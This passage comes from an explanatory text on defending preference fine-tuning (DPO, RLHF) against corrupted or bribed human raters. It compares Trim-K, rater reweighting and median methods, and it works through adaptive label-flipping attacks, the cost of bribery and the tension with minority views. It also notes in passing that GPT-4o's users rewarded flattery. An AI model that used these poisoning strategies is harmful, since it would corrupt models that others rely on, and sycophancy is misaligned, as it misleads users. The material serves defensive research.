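The first term is the bias from discarding honest comparisons, which is present even without an attack. The second is the largest effect that $K$ flips among the remaining comparisons can have.

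The earlier example about response length shows both effects. The five comparisons have differences of 0.31, 0.27, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.09, and training on the honest labels gives $\theta\approx0.51$. If an attacker flips the two largest, ordinary training gives about −0.04, while Trim-K with $K=2$ drops both and gives 0.24. But an attacker who expects the defence can flip the 0.23 and 0.18 comparisons instead. Trim-K then gives about −0.16, which is worse than having no defence.

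The experiments show a similar pattern. They used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data with 30% of the labels flipped, which the paper describes as a severe stress test. The table shows how far each policy ended up from the one honest DPO would have produced, measured by KL divergence on lists of 100 responses. Some versions add a penalty for moving the parameters away from the reference policy.

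| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest scores | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K works best against an attacker who flips exactly the labels that it drops. In the targeted attack, it dropped only 42% of the flipped labels, along with many honest ones, and did worse than ordinary DPO. Most of the improvement against this attack came from the penalty. Two older methods, designed for changes in the population of raters, scored 0.103 and 0.107, slightly better than Trim-K with the penalty. The correction for random noise was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. A developer who mistakes a targeted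 attack for random error and applies this correction can therefore make the attack much more damaging.

When all the labels were honest but the developer still prepared for 48,000 flips, Trim-K moved the policy by 0.018. A softer version, which keeps the high-scoring comparisons but gives them less weight, moved it by 0.007. Setting $K$ too low is riskier, because the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also assumes log-linear policies, and the tests on neural networks are preliminary.

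### Giving accurate raters more weight

A developer who collects feedback in rounds can learn whom to trust. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have each rater report a probability that one response is better. Later, customers' experience shows which response they preferred. The system then multiplies the rater's weight by

$$1-\alpha\times(\text{average squared error of the rater's reports})$$

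where $\alpha$ sets how quickly weights fall. With 100 raters and 100 rounds, their formula gives $\alpha\approx0.20$. Suppose customers always prefer the first response. After ten rounds, a rater who gave it a 90% chance each time has a weight of 0.98, and one who gave it 20% has a weight of 0.25.

Hao and Duan proved that with their method, the total extra error compared with following the best rater from the start grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while under simple averaging it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They also proved that raters who want to maximize their weight do best by reporting what they believe. In their model, taking the median report does not encourage honesty, because raters want the system to use their own report. The median method from Kleine Buening and colleagues avoids this problem because its raters care about the finished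 model instead.

The theorem sets no limit on how many raters can be corrupt, and Hao and Duan tested the method only on simulated raters. An attacker could build up influence with honest reports and use it later on the few prompts that matter. The customers who supply the right answers may also reward flattery, as GPT-4o's users sometimes did. Weights can only fall, so if newcomers started with a weight of 1, the inaccurate rater could open a new account and immediately count for more than the accurate one.

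### Labels, raters, accounts or money

These guarantees are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Method | What the guarantee counts |
|---|---|
| Margin of victory | Ballots, or raters if each casts one ballot |
| Vote among models | Raters, if the developer groups by rater |
| Fitting by Mandal and colleagues | Share of comparisons |
| Trim-K | Labels |
| Median by Kleine Buening and colleagues | One rater who lies alone |
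| Weights by Hao and Duan | No limit on corruption |

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also measures corruption by the number of labels flipped. Its attacker sees each honest label as it arrives and may flip up to $C$ labels in total, and the developer knows $C$. Yang and colleagues' lower limit on flips is also a number of labels.

Converting a limit on false labels into a limit on corrupted raters requires knowing who gave which labels. Suppose 20 busy raters gave 1,000 labels each and 8,000 occasional raters gave ten each, 100,000 in total. A method that withstands 1% false labels can withstand one corrupted busy rater or 100 corrupted occasional ones. If a busy rater accepts $500 and an occasional one $20, an attacker can exceed the limit for $520 by bribing one of each. Bribing only occasional raters would take 101 bribes and $2,020.

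None of the training methods in the table has a guarantee stated as the amount of money an attacker must spend, although money is a briber's main limit. A developer can estimate that amount by finding the cheapest set of raters whose combined labels exceed the corruption the method can withstand, which is a priced bribery problem. Capping the labels from each account raises the number of people an attacker must bribe, but it also makes false identities more useful.

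### The objection that robust methods silence minorities

Many of these methods protect against corruption by giving unusual labels less influence, which also reduces the influence of honest people with unusual views. Mandal and colleagues assume that all honest labels come from one true reward function, so someone with different tastes looks the same as an attacker. Suppose 100 honest raters prefer A to B by 80 to 20, and the developer prepares for 10% corruption. The method drops ten of the labels for B, leaving 80 for A and 10 for B. With $\beta=0.1$, this makes the trained policy's odds of A over B 1,024 times higher than if all the labels had been kept. If the developer prepares for 20% corruption, the method drops all 20 labels for B.

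Voting among models can have the same effect. If 30% of the raters in every group prefer B, all 101 models may vote for A. The result then withstands 50 corrupted raters, the maximum for 101 models, because the minority has lost in every group.

One reply is that ordinary RLHF does not protect minorities either. In the Pell Grant example, the response that helped poorer students lost even with no filter. Trim-K also avoids part of the problem because it chooses which comparisons to remove without looking at the labels, so it cannot single out dissenters. It may still remove many comparisons on a topic that matters mostly to a minority if the responses on that topic differ sharply.

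Developers can also protect groups of raters directly. *TPO* (2026) has separate protections for groups and for false labels, and reports accuracy for the group the model serves worst. But the group protection was off in its tests with flipped labels, so they do not show how well the two work together.

Protecting the worst-off rater may conflict with resisting corruption. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off rater, and Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that raters can manipulate it. Suppose nine raters value policy A at 0.9 and policy B at 0.5, while a tenth values A at 0.6 and B at 0.7. The worst-off rater gets 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B, so the method chooses A. If the tenth rater falsely reports valuing A at only 0.4, the method chooses B, and the value each of the other nine receives falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

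Any method that uses only labels must trade off resistance to bribed raters against responsiveness to honest ones. If 50 honest raters can change a result by disagreeing, then 50 paid raters can change it by giving the same labels. A larger margin of victory always means that a larger honest minority can lose.

A developer who has information beyond the labels can withstand more corruption, for example by verifying that raters belong to the groups they claim to represent, or by training separate models for groups that want different things. Both approaches need reliable information about who the raters are. Rater accounts are traded, so an attacker might be able to buy one that belongs to a member of a protected group.
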